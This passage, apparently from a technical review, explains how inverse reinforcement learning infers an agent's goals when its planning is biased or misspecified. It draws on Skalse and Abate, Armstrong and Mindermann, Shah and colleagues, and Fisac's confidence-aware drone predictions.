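Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes an observer can make about the agent and still learn an adequate reward function. They used two standards of adequacy. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best plans as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all plans in the same order.

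| Observer's planner model | Same best plans | Same ranking of all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If only the weight the model gives to randomness is wrong |

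The Boltzmann model can therefore meet the weaker standard even when an agent's errors don't follow the exponential formula, as long as no error is more common than the best action. The commuter who usually takes a longer route to work out of habit breaks this condition.

By the stronger standard, a wrong β does no harm in the analysis by Skalse and Abate (2023), *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, but it did a great deal in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues. The results differ because Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities, so a wrong β rescales all the inferred rewards by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. With limited data, as in the experiments, a wrong β can do harm. In their summary of the work, Skalse and Abate name studying limited data as a possible extension.

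None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world, even by the weaker standard. This result applies to any planner model whose predictions stay the same under reward changes that don't affect the value of plans, so more realistic models are likely to share the problem. The discount result also requires an environment in which the agent's actions make a difference. Even with the right planner model, an observer can't be sure that the inferred reward will produce the right plans after the environment's workings or the agent's discounting change. Skalse and Abate can guarantee the right plans only when the change is to the starting point.

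The guarantees may hold again if the observer can rule out most reward functions in advance. Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function. The walker in the corridor could want only A or B, so a single step helped predict what the walker would do in any building.

### How far off the inferred reward can be

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that an almost correct discount factor would give an almost correct reward, but left the question open. In 2024, they showed that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two rank all plans in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 means they are unrelated. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by planning with one when the other is correct.

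They consider this a better measure than the squared distance Hong and colleagues used. Doubling every reward changes the squared distance but not what the agent wants, and two tiny rewards with opposite meanings are very close by that measure. They also object that most real cases violate the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds.

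They prove four main results for an observer who knows the agent's exact action probabilities:

- A Boltzmann observer's error is guaranteed to stay below a given size only if the agent acts exactly like a Boltzmann agent whose reward function is within that distance of its own.
- A planner model tolerates small changes in behaviour only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. No model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward meets this condition, as long as the observer's candidates include all reward functions of some fixed size.
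- Any difference between the assumed and true discount factors, however small, can lead to an error of 0.5 or more. This holds for planner models that discount exponentially, in any environment where actions make a difference.
- Any difference between the assumed and true workings of the environment can do the same.

A nearly indifferent agent illustrates the second result. With β = 1, an agent that prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and one that prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75 per cent of the time. A change in behaviour of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can be large and still consist mostly of terms that don't affect the agent's choices.

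A slightly wrong discount factor can cause large errors. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at an inn on the way, and an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.8 when the true one is 0.9. The observer can add a bonus of 8 for reaching the inn and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. These cancel at a discount factor of 0.8, because 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the reward function still fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. At 0.9, the penalty counts as 9, which makes the inn worse by 1. A bonus of 8,000 and a penalty of 10,000 would make it worse by 1,000. The observer's data can't distinguish these reward functions, so an observer who later discovers the true discount factor and plans with the old reward may predict that the agent will avoid an inn it likes.

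The example for the environment's dynamics is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give 1 on average, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first still gives 1 for moving right, but the second gives −1.

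These are worst-case results, like the proof by Hong and colleagues, so a single contrived reward function is enough to break a guarantee. A reward function that gives a traveller 8,000 for reaching an inn and −10,000 for leaving it is not a plausible explanation of anyone's behaviour. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates to likely or simple reward functions, but the observer must then be confident that the true one is among them.

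### Measuring the forecast itself

Chan et al. and Hong et al. mainly measure errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's distance also measures error in the reward, but it puts an upper limit on the loss from planning with the wrong one. More recent work evaluates observers in situations they haven't seen.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead, act, then plan again, in systems with linear dynamics. Any goal that fits the observed actions also predicts the agent's next action exactly in every state on the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the observed states. Outside that region, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. An observer can therefore be wrong about the goal and still make accurate forecasts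 in some states outside the data. The result assumes that the observer has the right kind of planner model, and it covers only new states in the same system.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the planner model is correct, so *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) develops methods that aim to transfer the behaviour to new environments well on average. Bellot and colleagues instead calculate which decisions an observer can rule out for certain, but they assume the agent chooses the best option given its beliefs.

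*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining a new environment with a wrong planner model. Its observer chooses the environments in which to watch an expert, for example by changing the friction of an object that a robot operator has to move. The observer first tries each available environment, then picks the one where it would learn most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. The resulting rewards transferred as well as those from the comparison methods, with up to five times fewer demonstrations.

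Their main guarantees assume that the expert follows an entropy-based model close to the Boltzmann one, with a known level of randomness. If the expert departs from this model, for instance because the observer assumed the wrong level of randomness, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how much worse the expert's behaviour is than the model's. This error is much milder than in Skalse and Abate's worst cases, partly because the observer sees the expert in several environments and knows which features of the world the reward depends on.

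Even so, Villin and colleagues measure how good a plan is for the expert, and a biased expert may not follow the best plan. The best plan for the fisherman is to stay in the harbour, where he gets 7 instead of an average of 5. An observer who recovered his true reward and chose the best plan for him would score perfectly by this measure but would forecast the wrong choice on 73 per cent of days.

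## Modelling the deviations, and telling a bias from a preference

An observer who knew exactly what the fisherman wanted still predicted that he would stay in the harbour, because the observer's planner model left out the fisherman's mistake about the odds. To predict a biased agent, an observer needs a planner model that makes the same mistakes as the agent. Some researchers write such a model by hand, based on what makes planning hard, and others fit one to behaviour. Either way, they must make some assumption about which odd choices are mistakes and which reflect unusual preferences.

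### Agents that plan a little and then act

The usual planner models ignore the effort that planning takes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include it. One of their test settings is a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door and is then used up. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its only key on the first door and end up permanently stuck at a second because it can no longer get another key. A person watching would still have little doubt about which gem it wanted.

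The modelled agent first draws a search budget, which is the number of possible future states it will examine before it moves. Budgets vary at random, with very short and very long ones being rare, and under the settings of the main tests they average about 38 states. The agent then searches outwards from where it stands, choosing which state s to examine next by a Boltzmann rule:

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

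Here f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus an estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. In the gem maze the estimate is grid distance, which ignores walls and locked doors, so a short search can easily lead the agent to a door it should have left alone. When the budget runs out, the agent walks to the last state it examined. It plans again only when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

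The randomness is therefore in the plans. If the agent walks ten steps the wrong way and comes back for a key, this observer treats that as one poor plan, while a Boltzmann observer treats it as ten separate mistakes.

The observer tracks the agent with sequential Monte Carlo, which represents uncertainty with a set of guesses called particles. Each particle holds one goal and one partial plan. When the agent takes a step, the observer extends only the plans that have run out and weights each particle by how well it predicted the step. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer discards low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones. Some copies then get a new goal near the agent's current position, or a new plan from the point where the old one went wrong, so the observer can recover a goal it dropped too early.

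Some of the particles for the blue gem have small planning budgets, and their plans stop just behind the first door. These particles predict exactly what the agent does, so the weight on blue goes up when the agent opens the door, even though blue is now out of reach.

Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such mazes, six of which showed detours or failures. The limited-search observer's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgments, and a Boltzmann observer's at 0.51. The Boltzmann observer did badly on detours because it assigns a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its own steps, so its probability for the yellow gem stayed high after the agent had turned back for a second key.

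Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often the observer ranked the true goal first. The table gives the results halfway along the path. The last column is for a Boltzmann observer that received the agent's whole path in advance, to help it focus its calculations on the right states.

| Setting | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
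| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Gem maze | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Much of this advantage comes from needing less computation. Outside the small taxi world, the plain Boltzmann observer could not finish its planning, even though it took 154 seconds per step in the gem maze, compared with less than one for the limited-search observer. When given the path in advance, it matched or beat the limited-search observer late in the path in all four settings. The limited-search observer was also tested on agents that either planned perfectly or followed its own planner model. Its results on paths from real people are reassuring, though there were only five of them: three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of gem mazes and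 73 per cent of word puzzles.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

A person spelling "pear" with lettered blocks may bury a block they will need later because they did not plan far enough ahead. They may also build "paer" because they have the spelling muddled, or drop a block in the wrong place. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds the last two kinds of mistake to the limited-search agent. At each step there is a small chance that a scrambled version of the goal temporarily replaces the real one, and another small chance that the agent takes an action it did not plan.

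The model's inferences correlated with human judgments at 0.87 in the gem maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling task (27 people), across 16 paths in each designed to show particular mistakes. In one maze, an agent after the red gem wasted a key and locked itself out. People named the red gem as soon as the first door opened, and so did the model. The Boltzmann observer shifted to favouring yellow, the only gem still within reach without a key. In the spelling task, people who saw "paer" took the goal to be "pear", but the Boltzmann observer rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to build from there.

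On mazes where the agent took only a few false steps, the simpler Boltzmann model matched people slightly better than the full model. In the spelling task, the Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent corrected them within one or two moves, which made them look like slips. A richer planner model seems to matter most when a mistake lasts a long time or can't be undone.

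Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model's settings to the same judgments they then compared it with. For the gem maze, the best β for the Boltzmann model was 0.125, the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have narrowed its gap with the full model. The full model still beat the Boltzmann model across most other settings. In the spelling task, people usually worked out the goal even though they missed 30 per cent of the mistakes and correctly described only 20 per cent of the action mistakes.

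### Learning the bias from data

A planner model written by hand covers only the biases its writer thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting, when the student was in fact too optimistic about the time, may conclude that the student enjoys late nights of writing. An assistant acting on that belief might delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again. Chan and colleagues found that even a rough idea of the type of bias helps, but assuming the wrong type can mislead, as in the student's case.

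Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner. They used a neural network whose structure imitates the standard planning calculation. It takes a map and a reward function and returns action probabilities. Because its output changes smoothly with its inputs, they can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces a demonstrator's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

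One version of the method learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind another 1,000. The other version, which has no known rewards, starts with a network trained to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together on 8,000 demonstrations.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on a 14-by-14 grid. They included a perfect planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a myopic agent, and agents that were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner collects when it plans with the inferred rewards.

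| Observer | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a perfect one | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Same network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Same network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |
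| Learns the planner from no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |

When both methods used the network, learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming how the demonstrator plans. But with a perfect planner as demonstrator, the exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward, and the network versions recovered about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's approximate planning loses far more than learning the bias gains. Their figures support this only for agents without noise. With noisy agents, the exact calculation fell about 40 points behind both learned planners, so its precision helped only when its assumption about noise was right.

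Both versions used thousands of demonstrations that gave the agent's action in every square of the grid. Nobody has data like that on a person's planning, and none of the demonstrators was human.

### Agent models written as programs

A language model can supply a planner model from its general knowledge, so the observer needs far fewer observations. ROTE, the system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, has a language model write candidate programs and applies Bayes' rule to them. Each program names one action for each situation. The observer gives that action probability 1 − ε and shares the small remainder ε among the other actions. The prior favours short programs, and the forecast is a weighted vote among the best programs.

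The researchers wrote ten scripts for moving around a grid, such as patrolling or collecting green blocks. Some agents followed the scripts exactly, and ten people acted them out in their own way. ROTE predicted both kinds of agent better than a network trained to copy behaviour, a language model asked directly for the next action, and an automated form of inverse planning. The improvement reached 50 per cent in some cases. ROTE predicted the human players about as accurately as 25 people who made the same predictions. These predictors were more accurate than ROTE on purposeful tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner, and less accurate on repetitive ones.

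ROTE's programs also transfer to new environments. After 20 steps in one grid, the researchers moved a scripted agent to a different grid, and ROTE predicted its next ten actions without revising its programs. Its accuracy dropped but stayed above that of the alternatives. The test somewhat favours ROTE, since the agents were running short scripts. ROTE also predicted best in a household simulator where language models controlled the agents, though it only had to predict which of 19 kinds of high-level action would come next. Its forecasts there were significantly worse when the programs were forced into a rigid list of states and transitions.

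*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system that keeps the planner and uses a language model to write the rest of the agent model. LIRAS builds a formal description of the world and of what the agent may want, believe or find costly from text and pictures, then runs ordinary inverse planning. In one variant of the gem maze, the instructions say that a key can open any number of doors. An agent that turns towards one particular key could then be after either of two gems, whereas under the usual rules it was probably after one in particular. LIRAS and human participants both adjusted for this, but the other systems in the comparison did not.

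On the food-truck scenarios of Baker and colleagues, LIRAS correlated with human ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working directly from the same material, reached 0.52 and 0.45. When Ying and colleagues kept the written model but let the language model guess the probabilities, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, so the gain came from the explicit inference. The study measured agreement with human judgments about mental states and did not test predictions of action. LIRAS's planner is still Boltzmann-rational, so the system can attribute ignorance or laziness to an agent but not systematic bias.

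### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

All of these methods start with an assumption about how agents err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't learn how an agent errs from its behaviour alone. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair fits if p(R) = π.

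Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Several other strange pairs of planner and reward function also fit any policy. For a walker who goes straight to A in every building, they include the following:

| Reward function | Planner |
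|---|---|
| −1 for every step until A | Collects as much reward as possible |
| +1 for every step until A | Collects as little reward as possible |
| 0 for everything | Goes to A regardless of reward |
| 1 for a step towards A, 0 for any other | Takes the best immediate reward and never looks ahead |

The first row is the sensible reading. In the second, the walker loves walking but is very bad at getting what it wants. Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't distinguish the two readings. At β = 1, both give a probability of 0.88 for a step towards A in the original corridor.

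Watching an agent in more environments can settle some questions about its rewards, but it can't separate these pairs, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that whatever an assistant does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

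### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. They show that the empty explanations are among the simplest.

A program for the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour needs only one more instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", to generate the behaviour itself. A few more instructions turn that into a program for the third row of the table, a planner that ignores its reward and a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Adding two minus signs to the program for any pair gives the opposite pair, so simplicity can't separate the first row from the second.

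An observer with a simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the true pair is 20 bits longer than an empty one, its starting odds are about a million to one against, and observing more behaviour never changes them because both pairs predict every action equally well.

The claim that the true pair is longer is still a conjecture, though the result about opposite pairs doesn't depend on it. The argument for the conjecture is that a realistic account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full planner model would have to specify its size for each. The account would also depend on who gives it. Cultures differ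 in how they explain the same behaviour, and people who disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. The first two changes do not rule out the empty pairs. The third does, but other pairs that divide the complexity arbitrarily take their place.

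### What the ambiguity does to forecasts

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. Their theorem concerns what the observer still doesn't know, such as whether the walker wants A or is trying to avoid A and doing it badly. An observer unsure which explanation is right will make the same forecast in any building, whichever is true and whatever probability they give each.

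Simplicity is a good guide for this narrower purpose. ROTE in effect uses the third row of the table, a short program for the behaviour with no claim about what the agent wants. For a walker seen in many buildings, the shortest such program will probably contain something like "find the shortest path to A", because a list of turns for each building would be longer. That program can predict the walker's route in a new building even if we don't know whether the walker likes being at A.

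Shah and colleagues in effect tested this. They also checked how well each observer predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls were in different places.

| Observer | Reward recovered, twelve agents | Actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner from no starting point | 3% | 62–73% |
| Other network versions | 67–90% | 54–64% |
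| Exact calculation | 72% | 20–26% |

The observer that learned almost nothing about the rewards gave the best forecasts for all twelve agents. Its planner and its rewards were both wrong, and the errors cancelled, as they did for the fisherman on ordinary days. The exact calculation, which recovered 98 per cent of a perfect planner's reward, predicted about a quarter of that planner's moves. This may be partly because several moves are often equally good, which Shah and colleagues say makes high accuracy hard to reach.

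Two pairs can also match everything the observer has seen and still predict different behaviour in other situations. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, and Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will win. Both explanations fit the call, but they predict different behaviour in other hands.

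| Situation | Alice wants money and goes by the cards | Alice wants Bob to win and goes by his manner |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cards, Bob confident | calls | calls |
| Strong cards, Bob nervous | calls | folds |
| Weak cards, Bob confident | folds | calls |
| Strong cards, Bob shows her a weaker hand | calls | folds |

If the observer has seen only hands like the first, the forecast for the others depends on which explanation the observer believes. Two more hands would show which explanation is right. The last row differs from the others because it changes what Alice knows. Her estimate from the cards or from Bob's manner no longer matters, so only her preference determines her choice.

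A change in ability has the same effect. Suppose a chess player keeps losing rooks to traps five moves deep. He may want to win but not see far enough ahead, or he may not care about rooks. Both explanations predict the same moves until someone gives him a chess program to check his moves. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the observer has been predicting p(R) and now has to predict p′(R), with a new planner and the old reward function. A mistake in R that the old planner cancelled now makes the forecast wrong. A change in ability can even make the opposite pair matter again. The walker who is hopeless at getting what it loves would start avoiding A if lessons made it a competent planner.

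A policy that covers every situation would include what the agent does after the lesson or with the chess program, so the forecasts would agree again. But nobody has watched the agent in those situations yet. This is often the case with people who can be informed, trained or equipped, so distinguishing bias from preference matters for predicting what they will do, even though it doesn't matter for an agent that stays as it is.

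### Assumptions that separate a bias from a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, those who agree must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which preferences are likely.

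The methods described above already make such assumptions. The limited-search agent of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues always tries to get closer to its goal, so the hypothesis space excludes agents that try to fail. Shah and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly, in reply to the theorem.

| Assumption | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans in the same way in similar environments | Many planners made up to fit one environment at a time | The opposite pair |
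| The agent is close to optimal | The opposite pair | Whether a small oddity is a bias or a taste |
| The observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks | Planners that don't fit those tasks | Whether the agent plans the same way in other tasks |

The 3 per cent result came from dropping the second assumption while keeping the first. The first is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues call it strong because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks, and Ghosal and colleagues, who tested seven people, needed a different β for demonstrating a path than for comparing two paths. The third assumption usually requires that an experimenter can tell people what to want or that the task's purpose is obvious.

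Another reply is that many biases may be efficient shortcuts, if evolution or experience has taught people to use their limited thinking time well. A theory of these shortcuts would let researchers identify plausible planners before looking at behaviour. The limited-search agent rests on a version of this idea. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this approach could provide a prior over planners but consider it extremely difficult to carry out. They also object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

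An observer may also be able to look inside the agent. Alice's two strategies produce the same call, but one program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. An observer who could read the program would know whether she wanted to win or lose, but only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. With a human Alice, the observer would first have to find out what the relevant brain activity represents.

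## Estimating the agent's apparent rationality while watching it

A robot that shares a room with a walking person must predict where she will be in the next few seconds, so it rarely has the time or data to work out how she errs, as the observers in the last section tried to do. But it can detect when its model stops predicting her movements well, and make its forecasts less specific until the model works again.

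In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as a hidden quantity that can change from moment to moment, and their robot re-estimates it after every step the person takes. Most of the methods described so far fix β in advance or fit one value to each person.

### What β measures here

Their example is a small drone that has to fly across a room while a woman walks through it. The drone's planner model is the Boltzmann model. It assumes that she is heading for a known place by the most direct route, and it values each step by the distance she will have walked by the time she arrives:

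Q(x, u; g) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

Here x is her position, u is the step she takes and g is her goal. The first term is the length of the step, and the second is the distance left to the goal after it. As in the corridor, a one-metre step straight away from the goal is worth 2 less than one straight towards it.

Suppose she walks round a coffee spill that the drone can't detect. A drone with a fixed, high β assigns her detour almost no probability, and at every step it predicts that she will head straight for her goal. A few steps don't provide enough data to learn a better model of her, but estimating β alone is much easier.

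The estimate of β is higher the better the model explains what she is doing, so Fisac and colleagues call β model confidence. Walking round a spill is perfectly rational, so the low β in this case reflects a gap in the drone's map.

### One update

After each step, the drone works out which action took her from her last position to the present one. It then applies Bayes' rule to its belief b about β:

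new b(β) ∝ P(u | x; β) × b(β)

The drone considers only about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, because it has to repeat the calculation many times a second. To forecast her next step, it computes the Boltzmann probabilities for each β and averages them, weighting each β by its current probability.

For example, suppose she can step only towards her goal or away from it, and a step away is worth 1 less. The drone initially considers β = 0, 1 and 5 equally likely. She then steps away.

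| β | Belief before | Probability of a step towards the goal | Probability of a step away | Belief after she steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Before the step, the forecast probability of a step towards the goal was 0.74, the average of the third column. Afterwards it was 0.645 × 0.50 + 0.347 × 0.73 + 0.009 × 0.993, or 0.58. If she had stepped towards the goal instead, it would have risen to 0.80.

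A second step away from the goal lowers the forecast to 0.55. The forecast can never fall below 0.50, because the least rational walker in the drone's hypothesis space moves at random. If she keeps walking away, the drone becomes less sure where she will go next, but never comes to expect another step away.

### Letting old evidence fade

The model may describe the same person well for a minute and then badly, so Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift slowly back towards equal weights between observations. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write out an explicit rule for this. They take it from the journal follow-up to the 2018 paper, *Confidence-Aware Motion Prediction for Real-Time Collision Avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020):

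belief before the next step = (1 − ε) × belief after the last step + ε × starting belief

The next table shows why the rule matters. It compares a drone without forgetting to one with ε = 0.1, as the walker from the last example takes 20 steps towards her goal and then starts to walk away from it.

| Steps so far | Forecast of a step towards the goal, no fading | Forecast with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
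| 20 towards | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 20 towards, 1 away | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 20 towards, 2 away | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 20 towards, 3 away | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Without fading, the 20 good steps have pushed the probability of β = 0 close to zero by the time she changes course, so the drone's confidence in its model falls slowly. Fading fixes this but makes the forecast less confident for a walker who never deviates. Another way to forget is to use only the most recent steps, as *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) does for cars that may change speed unexpectedly.

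### Goals and confidence together

The drone often doesn't know where the person is going. If it has a list of places that people in the room tend to visit, it can keep a joint belief over every combination of β and goal. The update is the same as before, with one likelihood for each pair.

In the corridor with A on the left and B on the right, a step away from a goal is again worth 1 less than a step towards it. The table compares an observer who fixes β at 5 with one who starts with equal belief in all six combinations of goal (A or B) and β (0, 1 or 5). Neither observer discounts old evidence.

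| Steps seen | Probability of A, β fixed at 5 | Forecast of a left step, β fixed at 5 | Probability of A, β estimated | Forecast of a left step, β estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Left, left | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Left, left, right, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left, left, right, right, left | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The walker in the last two rows may be pacing up and down while talking on the phone. Once the pacing cancels out, it no longer affects the first observer's estimate, and one more step makes that observer certain of A again. The second observer has learned that neither goal explains this walker well, so the fifth step hardly changes the forecast.

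A joint belief is practical only when the unknown quantities have few possible values. For quantities with many possible values, such as the person's walking speed, Fisac and colleagues keep a single running estimate and update β as if that estimate were correct. They also suggest that the robot could use a fall in β to decide when to refit the rest of the model.

### From a forecast to a flight path

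The drone forecasts further ahead by repeating the one-step forecast from every position the person might have reached. This gives the probability that she will be in each part of the room at each future moment. The drone flies at 0.25 metres a second at most and she walks at about 1, so it may not be able to dodge her at the last moment.

The drone also strays from its plans because of inertia and air currents. FaSTrack, an existing method, calculates in advance how far it can stray. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) explains the calculation as a pursuit game. The plan moves in whatever way is hardest to follow, the disturbances are as bad as the designers allow for, and the drone follows the plan as closely as it can. The largest gap between them in this game is the tracking-error bound, which for this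 drone is a box around its planned position.

Fisac and colleagues count a collision whenever the drone enters a square of 0.3 metres centred on the person. The planner enlarges that square by the size of the box to cover the worst case for the drone's own movement, then adds up the probability that the person is inside the enlarged square. It rejects any point on a path where the sum exceeds 1 per cent.

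The planner applies the 1 per cent limit to each moment separately and uses the risk at the riskiest moment as its estimate for the whole flight. The true probability of a collision during the flight is at least that high, and usually higher. A plan with ten moments of 0.9 per cent risk would pass, but its true risk could be as low as 0.9 per cent, if the same movement by the person would cause all ten collisions, or as high as 9 per cent, if ten different movements would.

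Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this. An exact calculation would have to consider every path she might take, which is too slow. Treating the ten moments as independent would exaggerate the risk, because where she is at one moment largely determines where she is at the next. They also argue that because the drone keeps replanning, it can abandon a plan that turns out to be riskier than it first seemed. That is a good argument as long as the drone detects the added risk in time, but the 1 per cent is still a setting of the planner and not a measured collision rate.

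Low confidence in the agent's rationality can also leave a planner with too little caution, because at β = 0 the model describes someone who takes random steps, which mostly cancel out. In a corridor, a random walker has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking ten steps in a row to the left. A planner with a 1 per cent limit would therefore treat the spot ten steps to the left as free after ten steps, although anyone with a reason to go there could have reached it.

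### The test on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people under three conditions. They then replayed each walk while a simulated drone flew across the same space. In a separate demonstration, they flew a real drone around a person.

They compared their method with two drones whose β stayed fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. These values are extreme. If the person could only step a metre towards her goal or a metre away, the first drone would give the correct direction a probability of about 52 per cent, and the second would give the wrong one a probability of about 1 in 485 million.

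| Condition | Smallest distance between drone and person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model: people walk straight to a goal the drone knows | Similar for all three drones | Similar for all three drones |
| Unmodelled spill: people walk round a spill the drone doesn't know about | Almost always safe with estimated β; both fixed drones came closer | Shorter with estimated β than with either fixed value |
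| Unmodelled goal: people visit two known goals, then walk back to the start | Similar for all three drones | Several seconds shorter with estimated β than with either fixed value |

In the first condition, where the model is right, estimating β did no harm. Fisac and colleagues had expected the low-confidence drone to waste time by giving people too much room, but it did as well as the others, so this condition didn't distinguish between the methods.

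The second condition gives the best evidence for the method, which was both safer and faster there. Oddly, the low-confidence drone went closer to people in that condition than the drone that estimated β. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this, but random steps cancelling out may be part of the reason.

Both baselines used poor settings of β, at opposite ends of the scale. A moderate fixed β, or one fitted to earlier walks as Ghosal and colleagues did for their participants, would have been a stronger baseline. Because the walks were recordings, people could not react to the drone, which matches the planner model's assumption that they ignore it.

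### Confidence in other kinds of predictor

The update needs only the model's probability for the action the agent took, so it also works for predictors that have no goals or rewards. Nakamura and Bansal applied it to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts the movements of cars from their past positions, the road layout and nearby traffic.

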